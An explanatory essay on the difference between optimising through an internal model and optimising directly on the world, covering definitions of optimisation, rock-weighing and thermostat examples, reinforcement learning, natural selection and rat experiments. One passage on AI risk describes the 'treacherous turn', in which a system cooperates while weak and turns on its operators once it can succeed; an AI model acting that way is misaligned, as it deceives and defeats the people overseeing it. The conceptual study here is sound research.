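# Optimising through a model or directly on the world: the distinction and its use in judging AI risk

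## What does it mean to optimise through a model rather than directly on the world?

Researchers in AI safety use "optimisation" broadly, to mean any process that reliably brings about outcomes that rank high by some criterion and are rare among the possible ones. Natural selection is an example, and so is a person working out the quickest way to the airport. Natural selection is a direct-acting process, meaning that it evaluates candidates, or corrects itself, only through what happens in the world. Variants live or die, and those that do well leave more descendants. The traveller carries out a model-based process, which evaluates candidates on a stand-in for the world and then acts on the result. They compare a few routes on a map without driving any of them, then drive the one that came out best.

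Optimisation itself has no settled definition. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page on the problem, says that people tend to feel they know it when they see it, but that an exact definition has been hard to find. Two attempts recur, one based on scoring the outcome and the other on how a system responds when something disturbs it.

### Two definitions of optimisation

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed to score a process by how small a target it hits. The recipe needs a list of the possible outcomes and an ordering of them from best to worst. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one that the process reached, compare that with the total, and take the logarithm to base two:

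optimisation power in bits = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

In a toy puzzle with eight positions, a solver that reaches the best one scores log₂ 8 = 3 bits, because only one position in eight is at least that good. Reaching the second-best position scores log₂ 4 = 2 bits, because two in eight are at least that good. The worst position scores zero, since all eight are at least as good. Each further bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached, so a one-in-a-million outcome scores about 20 bits.

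The choice of ordering matters, because any string of thirty coin flips ranks first under some ordering. Yudkowsky saw this problem and answered that we should attribute a goal to a process only if naming its goal and power makes the overall description of what happens shorter. A coin that always lands heads needs no goal, because "it always lands heads" is already as short as a description gets. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, only how well a formal model fits the system. Even on that view the measure has some use, but every figure in bits depends on the chosen ordering and baseline.

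Commenters on Yudkowsky's post also complained that the formula leaves out the number of trials and the resources used. One compared the task of writing ten million bits in which no two neighbours differ with the task of writing ten million bits that play as a pleasant song. Only two strings satisfy the first task, all ones and all zeros, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. Far more strings make a pleasant song, so the song scores lower, even though a few lines of code can produce ten million ones and nothing so simple can produce the song. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only to someone who has already spotted the short program, and that it would be the harder one for a process guessing blindly against a pass-or-fail test. That seems right, but it also means that the bits describe only the result, not how it was produced.

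In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defined optimization by robustness, where Yudkowsky had used improbability. He defines an "optimizing system" as a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, despite disturbances along the way. A ball in a valley qualifies. So does a building site with its builders, materials and blueprint, because if someone takes down a wall at night, the builders put it up again in the morning. Billiard balls in motion do not qualify, because nudging one changes where the balls come to rest and nothing corrects the change. A bottle cap does not qualify either. It keeps water in the bottle, but the water starts there, so the target set is no smaller than the starting set, and the cap does not return any water that escapes.

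One of Flint's examples is a short program that computes the square root of two. The program starts with a guess of x = 1 and repeatedly moves it a small step downhill on the function (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² equals two. At x = 1 the slope is 4 × 1 × (1 − 2) = −4, so with a step size of 0.001 the next guess is 1.004. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the slope there is 84, the next guess is 2.916, and the program works its way back down to 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after a change like that. Flint counts every number that the machine can represent as a workable starting point, which is too generous, because from −1 the program settles on *minus* the square root of two, whose square is also two. So −1 lies outside the basin of starting points that lead to 1.414, which fits Flint's own statement that every basin has an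 edge.

Robustness comes in degrees. If a robot in the valley has the job of getting the ball to the bottom, the ball will get past a barrier that would otherwise have stopped it. Flint also declines to divide the system into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. One can draw that line between the robot and the ball, but he thinks the question has no answer for a tree, which regrows after someone cuts it at the trunk. *Discovering Agents* (2022), a paper on how to identify agents, calls the proposal insightful and observes that it leaves open which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which part is its environment. Flint would probably accept that description, but it is a gap for someone who wants to know whether a particular piece of software contains a planner.

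### Model, search and policy

The ball and the builders both satisfy Flint's definition, but only the builders have a blueprint and some idea of what will happen if they leave out a beam. Describing that difference requires a few more terms.

A model, or world model, is an internal structure that predicts what would follow from an action before anyone takes the action. Quanta Magazine compared it in 2025 to a snow globe that an AI system carries around inside itself and uses to test decisions before applying them. The technical literature writes the same idea as a probability distribution. In the version that Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) give in *World Models*, a survey of the field, a world model approximates

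p(next state, next observation, reward | current state, action)

where the "state" is a summary of whatever matters for predicting the future. Put in a situation and an action, and out comes a forecast. The survey also admits that usage has not settled. Some researchers mean just this forecasting function, learned from data, while others mean a general-purpose simulator that supports reasoning about causes and about what might have been.

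Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, use "model" in a weaker sense. They require only that a network represent the present state of the world in a form that some simple function can read off its internal activity. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose control network tracks the robot's position on a simplified floor plan. The network doesn't have to work out what would happen if the robot turned left. However, they decline to say that a program has a model of noughts and crosses if it predicts every board from a stored table of move sequences, even though it makes no mistakes. On their account, perfect performance therefore doesn't prove that a system has a model, and one has to examine its internal workings to find out.

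Search means generating several candidates, scoring each, and choosing by the score. Planning uses a model to search over sequences of actions. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action, given what it has observed and any goal it has been given. For example, "switch the heating on below 19 degrees" is a policy that an agent can follow without search or planning.

### The pile of rocks

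In 2021 the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed sorting optimisation processes by where the things they compare are located. A route planner compares database entries that represent roads, while water running downhill follows the hill itself, without using a model of it. He called the first kind of process search in the map and the second search in the territory, and he explained the distinction with a pile of rocks.

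The task is to find the heaviest rock that is no heavier than a reference weight. Suppose the reference weighs 50 g and the rocks weigh 31, 47, 52, 49 and 60 g.

The territory version uses a balance with two pans. You weigh each rock from the pile against the reference. If the rock is heavier, you throw it away. If it is lighter, you weigh it against the best rock so far and keep the heavier of the two as the new best.

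| Rock | Against the reference | Against the best so far | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 g | lighter | no rival yet | 31 g |
| 47 g | lighter | heavier than 31 g, replaces it | 47 g |
| 52 g | heavier, goes out | – | 47 g |
| 49 g | lighter | heavier than 47 g, replaces it | 49 g |
| 60 g | heavier, goes out | – | 49 g |

That takes seven weighings, five against the reference and two against the best rock so far. The person at the balance sees only which pan goes down, and never learns the mass of anything. The table gives masses in grams only for the reader.

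In the map version, you use a scale that gives readings instead of a balance. You weigh the reference and the five rocks, type the six readings into a spreadsheet, and then work down the column without touching the rocks again. The first rock, at 31, is below the reference's 50, so it is the best so far. The 47 is below 50 and above 31, so it becomes the best. The 52 is above 50, so you reject it. The 49 is below 50 and above 47, so it becomes the best, and you reject the 60 because it is above 50. These are the seven comparisons from the table, in the same order and with the same results, so the answer is again 49.

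This time, though, the answer is a number in a cell, and somebody still has to find the matching rock in the pile. Wentworth notes that this could be a nuisance if nobody labelled the rocks while weighing them. The balance version doesn't need this step because its answer is the rock itself.

The two versions use the same algorithm and reach the same result, and differ only in the objects they compare. Yudkowsky's measure gives both the same score, log₂ 5 or about 2.3 bits, because each reaches the best of five outcomes.

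Both searches take place in the physical world, since a spreadsheet is a physical thing too, but the spreadsheet's entries stand for something else. The entry 52 predicts which way the balance would tip if someone put that rock opposite the reference, and the search can use the prediction without anyone lifting the rock. In that modest sense, the column of numbers is already a model. The same column could also be used to find the heaviest rock, and this reusability is a large part of why people build models.

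The example is deliberately artificial because it holds the algorithm fixed. In practice, Wentworth says, what people call search algorithms mostly run on maps, and the feedback devices that engineers call controllers mostly run on the territory. His distinction is therefore close to, but not the same as, the earlier one between selection and control that Abram Demski drew in *Selection vs Control* (2019).

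### Three properties that come apart

The term "model-based" combines three separate properties: the process contains a model, it searches over that model, and it acts on what the search finds. Each property requires the one before it, so only four combinations are possible, and a household contains examples of all four.

A thermostat has none of the three. It compares the room's temperature with a setting and switches the boiler on or off. Someone trying unfamiliar keys in a door one after another is also optimising directly on the world, as long as they have no idea which key is likelier to fit. This is search, but the candidates are real keys and the score comes from the real lock.

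A more advanced heating controller contains a model but does not search over it. Suppose it stores how fast the house warms up, say two degrees an hour. The house is at 16 degrees and the owner wants 20 by seven in the morning, so the controller divides four by two and starts the boiler at five. It predicts the effect of its own action but does not compare alternatives. Demski suggests that guided missiles may work like this, with a simple model that tracks the target and a formula that sets the steering, though he is not sure about actual missiles. People easily miss this combination because "model" tends to suggest deliberation.

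Suppose someone has a route planner on her phone but has decided to stay at home. The planner contains a model of the road network and has searched it thoroughly, but she doesn't drive anywhere. If she changes her mind and follows the route, she and the phone together have all three properties, although the software has not changed. Whether a system "acts on the result" can therefore depend on where one draws its boundary, and Flint's definition left open where to draw it.

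A person who compares the routes in her head and then sets off has all three without any help. So does a chess program that tries many moves on an internal board and then plays one in a match. Acting also tests the search in a way that it could not test itself. Demski points out that a search can do no better than its model allows, while the action's true consequences are what finally count.

This matters for AI risk because, according to *Defining optimization*, the danger of powerful AI systems comes from their ability to optimise their environment strongly. A process that acts directly on the world has to try a harmful course before it can settle on it, and somebody may notice the attempt. A process that searches over a model can compare harmful courses and settle on the most effective one before doing anything visible. People worry most about the "treacherous turn", in which a system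 cooperates while it is weak and turns on its operators once it can succeed. In 2019, Demski guessed that a powerful optimiser without internal search might still be severely misaligned, meaning that it pushes the world towards things its designers never wanted, but would not do so through an explicitly planned treacherous turn. He added that nobody yet understood such systems well enough to be confident of this.

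## Is this one distinction or several?

Wentworth's "map" and "territory" are one of at least half a dozen pairs of terms for roughly this contrast. The pairs mostly classify a route planner the same way, so people tend to use them interchangeably. But they differ in how they classify natural selection, thermostats and robots that look up their next move in a table. Demski's summary page for *Selection vs Control*, last edited in 2021, describes his pair as an attempt to split "optimization process" into "several analogous-but-distinct concepts".

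### Selection and control

Demski's standard example of selection is simulated annealing, a common optimisation algorithm. The program builds a candidate, such as a set of weights for a neural network, scores it, alters it and scores it again. It keeps improvements, and early in the run it also accepts some changes for the worse to avoid getting stuck near a mediocre answer. The program can build any candidate, and a candidate's score does not depend on which others came before it. Bad early candidates do no harm, because only the final output matters.

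His example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which flies once and cannot return to the launcher to try a different turn. Each correction also changes which corrections remain possible. *Control vs Selection*, a later post that applies the distinction to civilisation, describes a hypothetical device that can teleport you to any point in space and back. With it, you could find the missile's target by selection, visiting one point after another until you reached the right one.

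The difference makes Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power hard to apply to the missile. With annealing, anyone can list the possible outcomes and compare the result with a random draw. The missile takes only one path, so the other "possible outcomes" are flights that never happened, and somebody has to decide which of them to count, such as whether to include flights with the engine off. Demski calls the missile case very subjective.

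Demski tried three criteria that might lie behind the examples. One was perfect feedback. A selection process seems to get an exact score for each option, while a missile gets the full result only when it is too late to use it. The criterion has some merit, because if scoring takes no effort you can check every option, and if it takes far too much you have to commit to one option and make it a good one. But stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, scores the weights on small random samples of data and so gets noisy feedback. A chess program doesn't have access to the true value of a move either. Demski counts both as selection, and he notes that a thermostat with a flawless thermometer would still be a controller.

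Demski also considered a criterion based on whether earlier choices affect later ones, but it fails on the "multi-armed bandit", the problem of a gambler facing a row of slot machines with different, unknown payout rates. Pulling one lever doesn't change the other machines, so by this criterion the gambler is selecting. Demski calls it control because she is playing with real money and every pull counts. If machine A pays out six times in ten, each pull on an untried machine B gives up an expected 0.6 of a win on A.

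Demski's third criterion, which he thought best, was whether an algorithm is offline or online. An offline algorithm can produce bad results for a million steps as long as its final result is good, whereas an online one has to do acceptably throughout, like software that serves live customers. He gives natural selection as a counterexample, because he considers it obviously a selection process, yet it looks more like an online algorithm. Natural selection is a leading example of the selection category, but one commenter checked it against the four features of selection that open Demski's post and found only one of them, direct feedback on each variant. Evolution can only modify variants that already exist, a variant's worth depends on the creatures around it, and there is no final output.

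Demski ended by suggesting that selection and control might be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object. Someone who wants to know how a chess program will do in a match can treat it as a controller, while someone studying its search through possible moves can treat it as a selection process. He added that he was probably still somewhat confused about the issue.

### Map and territory

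Wentworth thinks his own distinction is usually what people mean when they talk about selection and control. His reason is that an objectively defined space of options exists only inside a model. The paths that the missile did not take, for example, are counterfactuals that exist only in somebody's description of the missile. This applies even to evolution. DNA sequences seem to form a natural space of options, but evolution has sampled hardly any of them, since a stretch of just 100 DNA letters has 4¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰.

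The argument works better for the missile than for his own pile of rocks. Five real rocks are a definite set of options, which anyone can list without a model. So the two distinctions divide cases differently. Natural selection and the search with the balance count as selection in Demski's terms and as optimisation in the territory in Wentworth's. The heating controller that works out when to start the boiler counts as control, but it uses a map.

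Other writers make prediction central. LessWrong's *Optimization*, a definition that Yudkowsky edited in May 2026, describes an optimisation process as "searching for actions and plans predicted to hit" improbable targets. Taken literally, this excludes natural selection, which involves no prediction. Raymond Douglas's *Optimisation*, also from May 2026, contrasts behaviour guided by predictions with behaviour shaped by selection. In a footnote, he counts an entity as predictive if it makes predictions or was crafted by an entity that does. A thermostat would then be predictive, because an engineer foresaw what it would do, whereas Wentworth groups thermostats with water running downhill.

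### Internal search and outward behaviour

Demski was responding to *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which holds that whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure (the algorithm it runs), not on what it achieves. In a review of Demski's post, Adam Shimi preferred to base the whole distinction on this contrast. He calls search inside a system "internal optimization" and whatever meets Flint's definition "external optimization", and treats the first as a subset of the second.

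A reply in the same thread disputed this, arguing that a search relies on the system's own model, so if the model is wrong, the system may not optimise anything outside itself. For example, a satnav loaded with the map of the wrong city will compute an excellent route on that map but won't get its driver to the destination. Shimi answered that the program still pushes its own variables towards a target, since they settle on the best-scoring answer. Both points seem right. The satnav optimises in Flint's sense if we draw the boundary around the computer, but not if we include the car and the streets.

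A commenter in the thread also raised a case that is hard to classify. To minimise (x − 3)², a program can differentiate the function, set the slope 2(x − 3) to zero and read off x = 3. The program has an objective and finds the optimum, but it never compares two options, so it does not search. The commenter still counted it as an internal optimiser, and complained that Flint's definition does not easily fit optimisers that do not work by repeated improvement. Shimi thought the computer's initial state could serve as the starting point.

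### Model-based and model-free learning

Machine learning has an older pair of terms that comes with formulas. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards. Many methods estimate a quantity written Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s and acting well from then on. A model-free method called Q-learning updates the estimate after each real step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

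Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the situation it has landed in, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards, and α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. A model-based method called value iteration replaces the experience with a forecast:

Q(s, a) ← Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

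The sum is over every situation s′ that might follow. Each term is weighted by p, the model's probability for s′, and R is the reward the model predicts for that transition.

Suppose a taxi driver is learning how good it is to turn left at a junction, and the journey ends soon afterwards. Four times in five the turn gets her there quickly and she earns 10 points. Otherwise she hits traffic and earns nothing. Her current estimate is 5, and the learning rate α is 0.1. Under the model-free rule, she has to make the turn to learn anything. A quick trip raises the estimate to 5 + 0.1 × (10 − 5) = 5.5, and a slow one lowers it to 4.5. After many trips the estimate will hover around 8. Under the model-based rule, if she already knows the odds, she can compute 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 without making the turn.

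*A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines a model by how it can be used. A model lets you query any action in any situation, in any order, as people do when they plan in their heads. Without one, an agent has to carry on from wherever its last action left it. This definition is useful, but the imaginary teleporter would satisfy it too, since it lets you try any point in any order, even though every trial happens in the real world. So being able to go back and try again is not quite the same as having a representation of the world.

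Moerland and colleagues also sort methods by what they store. Some store a permanent "global" solution that covers every situation, such as a full table of Q values. Others compute a "local" solution for the current situation and then discard it.

| | Uses a model | Stores a global solution |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | yes | no |
| Model-based reinforcement learning | yes | yes |
| Model-free reinforcement learning | no | yes |

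A method can count as planning under one criterion but not the other. Value iteration uses a model, as planners do, but produces a permanent table, as learners do. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, also combines a model with a stored solution. Moerland and colleagues put both in the middle row and admit that the boundary between the two research fields has generally been vague.

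These labels describe what designers build into a system. The 2020 survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* also covers "implicit" model-based methods, which train the model and the planning end to end instead of building and training them separately.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, borrows a pair of terms from statistics. A direct optimiser works out an answer afresh each time it meets a situation. An amortised optimiser learns from a collection of past situations and good answers, and from then on it maps each new situation straight to an answer. In symbols:

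direct: for each situation s, find the action a that maximises score(s, a)

amortised: choose φ once, so that f_φ(s) is close to a good answer across the whole collection; then answer every new s with f_φ(s)

The function f is typically a neural network, and φ is its weights. "Amortised" is an accounting term for spreading a cost over time. Suppose a planner needs ten seconds for each chess position, while training a network takes a million seconds and running it takes almost none. The network then saves time overall if it is used on more than 100,000 positions. However, the quality of its answers depends on how well it generalises from the positions it was trained on, whereas the planner can keep searching as long as it has computing time.

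Millidge says his distinction between direct and amortised optimisation is closely related to the one between model-based and model-free learning, with planners on the direct side and learned policies on the amortised side. It matches Moerland and colleagues' second criterion better than their first. For example, a robot might follow a table computed by value iteration. The method is model-based because the computation uses a model throughout. But it is also amortised, because the heavy computation is finished before the robot acts, and the robot then only looks up entries.

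The word "direct" is easy to misread here. Millidge uses it for computing an answer on the spot, which in practice usually means searching over a model, as a chess engine does. A direct-acting process is close to the opposite, because it relies on trials in the world. Natural selection, for example, is direct-acting but computes nothing on the spot. In *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, Marino, Piché and colleagues write of "direct amortized mappings", which would be a contradiction in Millidge's vocabulary.

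### Does the distinction dissolve?

Some readers of Wentworth's proposal doubted that there was a distinction. They argued that a map is part of the territory, so the two searches for the right rock differ only in where the information is located.

This is true, but it matters where the information is, because a spreadsheet entry can be wrong. If someone swaps two rocks after the weighing, the spreadsheet search will still give its old answer, while the search with the balance will weigh the rocks that are actually there.

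A related complaint is that most real cases involve both kinds of optimising. Someone looking for an ice cream stand in a park follows the map on her phone until she is close, then looks around, then checks the phone again in case she has walked past it. A single process can therefore switch between a model and the world many times, but that doesn't make reading the phone and looking around the same activity.

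The thermostat is a harder case, because one can describe it as using a very crude map that records little about the room except whether it is too cold. The same device could regulate the water level in a bath or the speed of a car, which suggests how little its "map" contains. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of reading precise by proving that whenever a system keeps things within acceptable limits, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently.

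A simplified thermostat illustrates their construction. It switches the heating off at 21 degrees and on at 19, and the room gains a degree per step with the heating on and loses one with it off. In normal running only four combinations occur: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. Each leads to another of the four, so the system never leaves this set. An observer can therefore attribute to the thermostat the "belief" that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees when the heating is on, and at 20 or 21 when it is off.

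Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that such a model may be trivial. Their theorem also applies to a doorstop, which has only one state and therefore one belief that never changes, and they see little reason to take that interpretation seriously. A detective eliminating suspects is at the other extreme, because her beliefs change in response to evidence.

Philosophers have had a similar argument about the Watt governor, a device that regulates steam engines. As the engine speeds up, two spinning metal balls swing outwards and close the steam valve. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) discusses Tim van Gelder's use of the governor as an example of control without representations. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) offers a compromise, in which the governor is best thought of as *being* a model of its environment, from an observer's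 point of view, without *having* one. We can justify saying that a system has a model if that hypothesis leads to new, testable predictions. A satnav easily meets this test, because knowing that it has a map lets us predict that marking a bridge as closed will change the route before the car has moved. Calling the thermostat's switch a belief about the room doesn't let us predict anything we couldn't already predict from the wiring diagram.

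Even if the thermostat has a crude model, it does not compare what would happen with the heating on and with it off. The objection therefore weakens the distinction between having a model and lacking one, but not the distinction between searching over a model and not searching.

### Where the boundary goes

The classification also depends on the observer. Virgo and colleagues list three things an observer must choose before describing a system as a regulator: its boundary, its goal, and how it is supposed to achieve that goal. The choice of boundary determines how to classify a guided missile that searches an internal map. *Selection vs Control as distinguishing different types of "space of possibilities"* points out that the missile is a control process if the possibilities are real flights, and a selection process if they are the routes represented inside it.

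Gradient descent, the method behind almost all current AI systems, shows how much depends on this. It works like Flint's square-root program, except that it moves a network's weights downhill on the network's error:

w ← w − η × (slope of the error at w)

where η is the step size. Douglas lists gradient descent on Atari games as a selective process. A commenter objected that it has no population, no rejected candidates and no competition, and another replied that one can see it as choosing among all the small steps available. On either view it works on the network's actual weights. It tries them, measures the error, adjusts them and tries again. That makes it a direct-acting process, although a purist could say that the slope is itself a small forecast, good for one short step.

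However, the error usually comes from a different setting than the one where people will use the network. Demski mentions a robot whose controller learns in a physics simulation because simulated trials are cheaper. For example, an imaginary robot might have to push a box exactly one metre, with a single weight, w, that sets how hard it pushes. In the simulator the box slides 2w metres, so the squared error is (2w − 1)² and its slope is 4(2w − 1). Starting from w = 0.2 with a step size of 0.1, the slope is −2.4, so the next weight is 0.44. The weight then moves to 0.488 and 0.4976 and settles at 0.5, where the error is zero. The real floor is rougher, and the box slides only 1.6w metres on it, so the finished robot pushes the box 80 centimetres instead of one metre.

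| Boundary drawn around | What counts as the world | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| The training program | The weight and its error in the simulator | Direct-acting: it changes the real weight and corrects itself by the measured error |
| The laboratory, up to and including the robot's use | The real floor | Model-based: it tries out weights on a simulator, then acts on the result |
| The finished robot | The real floor | Depends on what the network computes |

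The arithmetic is the same in the first two rows. Within the training program, the optimisation succeeded completely, but the laboratory was searching on a faulty model and missed by 20 centimetres. If the laboratory had trained the robot on the real floor, there would have been no stand-in to go wrong. A chatbot's stand-in is looser, since much of it is text rather than a simulator, but training still scores the network on something other than its future conversations.

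The other two rows don't determine the third. This robot has one number inside it and plainly does not plan. A network with billions of weights might or might not contain a model and search over it, and the training rule would look the same either way.

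## Which natural and artificial processes fall on which side?

The robot with one number inside it is easy to classify because it contains so little to inspect. Most cases need more care, and three questions help most in classifying them. Does the process evaluate candidates in the world or on a stand-in? Does it have a model that it learned? Does it search over that model?

### Water and bacteria

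A stream generates no candidates. Gravity pulls the water down the nearest slope. If that slope leads into a hollow, the water collects there until the hollow fills, even when a much lower valley lies just over the rim. Nothing in the water represents the valley, so the valley doesn't affect where the water goes.

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* comes closer to trying things out. It swims in a roughly straight line for about a second, then tumbles on the spot, which leaves it pointing in a more or less random new direction. It delays its next tumble while the concentration of food is rising. To detect a rise, it needs a memory of a few seconds, which consists of chemical tags on its receptors that lag behind the current signal.

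Suppose a bacterium swims 25 micrometres a second, and its runs last 1.5 seconds on average when they head towards food and 1 second when they head away. A typical pair of runs takes it 37.5 micrometres forward and 25 back, so it gains 12.5 micrometres without having chosen either direction. It can test a direction only by swimming in it, cannot predict what it would find in another direction, and cannot return to the best of its earlier runs. It is therefore a controller with a random element, and uses neither a model nor a search.

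### Natural selection, the awkward case

Natural selection is the standard example of optimisation without a model, but it fits badly into the schemes people use to classify other processes. *Selection vs Control* explains it by starting with a filter, which accepts some items and rejects others. One pass through a filter achieves little, since picking the best of 1,000 random candidates gains only about ten bits on Yudkowsky's measure. Natural selection gets much further because the survivors reproduce with small changes, and the next pass starts from their offspring.

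Natural selection optimises directly on the world because it selects among living organisms. Most other powerful selection processes run on a representation. Simulated annealing usually scores a description of a design, and a chess program scores positions that exist only in its memory. Anyone who assumes that selection always uses a model, or that a process without a model must be a simple feedback device, will misclassify natural selection.

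Engineers have built versions of evolution that use a model. Estimation-of-distribution algorithms, which *Selection vs Control* mentions, keep a statistical model of the candidates that score well and use it to decide what to try next. If nine of the ten best bridge designs in a batch have a wide base, most of the next batch will have one too. When each test takes a lot of time or money, it can even be worth using the model to plan the next test. Nothing comparable steers mutation in nature. Some biologists describe a species' gene pool as a record of the environments its ancestors survived, which is reasonable, but nothing uses that record to predict how an untried variant would do.

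Natural selection also cannot change how an animal responds at the moment it meets a particular situation. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on optimisers that contain other optimisers, quotes the psychologists Tooby and Cosmides, who describe organisms as "adaptation-executers" that carry out whatever mechanisms served their ancestors. Natural selection has no model, but some of the mechanisms it produced are brains that use one to predict and plan.

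### Dennett's four creatures

In the 1990s the philosopher Daniel Dennett sorted creatures into four levels by what they test and where they test it.

"Darwinian" creatures have fixed behaviour. Those that eat poisonous mushrooms die, and those born with an aversion to them leave offspring. "Skinnerian" creatures, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, vary what they do and repeat what is rewarded. One that gets ill after eating a red mushroom avoids red mushrooms afterwards. This is roughly model-free learning, and it helps only if the first mistake isn't fatal.

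"Popperian" creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, can test an action in an internal model before trying it in the world. A creature that knows red mushrooms contain poison and that poison kills can reject the mushroom without tasting it. As Popper put it, our hypotheses die in our stead. "Gregorian" creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also borrow thinking tools from their culture, such as words, maps or a field guide to fungi.

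Darwinian and Skinnerian testing both happen in the world, but Darwinian testing is done on whole animals and Skinnerian testing on single actions. A Popperian creature tests on its own model. A Gregorian creature can also use models that other people made, so the traveller with a route planner is at the top of the scale. The levels describe abilities more than species. For example, someone who plans her journeys will still pull her hand off a hot stove without planning.

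### Habit and planning in rats

Psychologists argued for decades about which of these levels rats reach. Many behaviourists held that reward strengthens responses, so that a rat in a maze learns only which way to turn at each junction. Edward Tolman thought that rats learn the layout. In an experiment he published with C. H. Honzik in 1930, hungry rats ran a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end and another never did. A third group found nothing for ten days, then food from the eleventh day on. If reward teaches the turns, the third group should have improved slowly from then on. Instead, its errors fell almost at once to the level of the rats that had always found food.

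So these rats had learned something about the maze before they had much reason to use it. It is less clear whether they used this knowledge to plan. The unfed rats had also made somewhat fewer errors over time, which suggests that getting out of the maze was a small reward in itself.

In 1946 Tolman and two colleagues trained rats to take a roundabout path to food, then blocked that path and offered 18 straight ones fanning out from the start. Just over a third of the rats took the path that pointed almost directly at where the food had been, compared with about one in 18 expected by chance. But a lamp stood near the food, and critics pointed out that a rat could have run towards the light without using a mental map.

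A later method gives a clearer answer. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then made the food unattractive by pairing it with illness. They then checked whether the rats still pressed the lever.

*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates an experiment of this kind, setting the reward for the food at +1 before the illness and −1 after it. If the rat relies on a stored value for pressing the lever, like the Q values of model-free learning, that value is still near +1 after the illness, because the rat has never pressed the lever and received the bad food. If the rat instead predicts that pressing brings pellets and combines this with what it now knows about pellets, it values pressing at −1 before it presses again. No food can arrive during the test,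 because the rat could then learn the new value by trial and error. Psychologists call this an extinction test.

*Stimulus control of habits* shows how a habit behaves under these conditions. Rats learned which lever to press at each signal to get sucrose pellets. One group then received injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, paired with the pellets, and the other group received injections of ordinary salt.

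| Stage | What the rats did | Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing pellets with injections | The lithium group came to eat far fewer pellets | F(1,18) = 36.84, p < 0.001 |
| Lever test with no pellets | Both groups pressed about equally, and mostly on the right lever | p > 0.40 |
| Lever test with pellets | The lithium group pressed less | F(1,18) = 19.31 |

The F statistic compares the difference between the groups with the variation within them, and chance alone tends to produce values around 1. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. The lithium group had clearly come to dislike the pellets but kept working for them as long as none arrived, which is what we would expect if they were acting on stored values.

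Rats with less training can pass the same kind of test. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* used 13 rats and devalued the food more gently, by letting them eat their fill before the test. After one training session, the rats pressed the lever less when they were full of the food it delivered than when they were full of something else (F(1,11) = 8.59, p < 0.05). The effect had faded by the second test, after six sessions.

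Practice doesn't always turn planning into habit. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, 44 rats that pressed for alcohol were still sensitive to devaluation as a group after at least 100 sessions, though individuals differed. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failures to induce habits experimentally in people. The safer conclusion is that a rat can act on stored values or on a forecast, and that its pressing looks the same either way until the food's value changes. Passing the devaluation test takes only a one-step forecast. A rat that passes has a model, but it may search over it only in the limited sense of comparing pressing with not pressing.

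### From the bottle cap to the chess program

Demski's *Selection vs Control* orders a series of cases by how much they resemble an agent. The first is a bottle cap, which has no real sensors or moving parts. The next is a thermostat, which stores its target temperature. Demski notes that a similar device could work without a stored target if it had enough sensors and corrections working together. He thinks of plants as very complex thermostats of this kind, which achieve complicated things with no apparent stored target.

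Plants show that the boundaries are blurred. Young sunflowers follow the sun west during the day and turn back east overnight, under the control of an internal clock. The clock predicts the sunrise but not the effects of turning one way or the other, so it does not count as a model in the sense used here.

The guided missile comes next, as the case that may have a model without any search. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sets out the standard engineering recipe for a controller of this sort. In simplified form:

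forecast = A × last estimate + B × last action

new estimate = forecast, moved part of the way towards the sensor reading

action = −K × new estimate

The model consists of A, which describes how the system moves, and B, which describes how it responds to steering. K sets how strongly the controller reacts. Suppose a missile was 30 metres to the right of its proper line a second ago. The model predicts that it is now 40 metres off, and the sensor reads 44. If the controller gives both figures equal weight, it estimates 42 metres, and with K at 0.1 it orders 4.2 units of steering to the left. Engineers did the optimising beforehand, when they worked out the best K from A and B, so the controller never compares possible turns.

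Zhu also describes model predictive control, which does compare possible actions. At every step, the controller looks for the best sequence of actions over the next stretch of time, carries out the first action, and repeats the calculation with fresh sensor data. A missile with this controller would be planning. At the other extreme, the classic guidance rule turns a missile in proportion to how fast the line of sight to its target is rotating, without a model of the target's movement. Guided missiles could therefore fall into three different categories, depending on their software.

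A chess program is a controller in the match but uses search to choose each move. Demski considers putting search inside a controller the best known way to build a powerful one. A route planner has a similar structure if the system includes the car and driver. In both cases people supplied the model. Surveyors provided the road map and a programmer provided the rules of chess, even if the traffic forecasts or the scoring of positions came from data.

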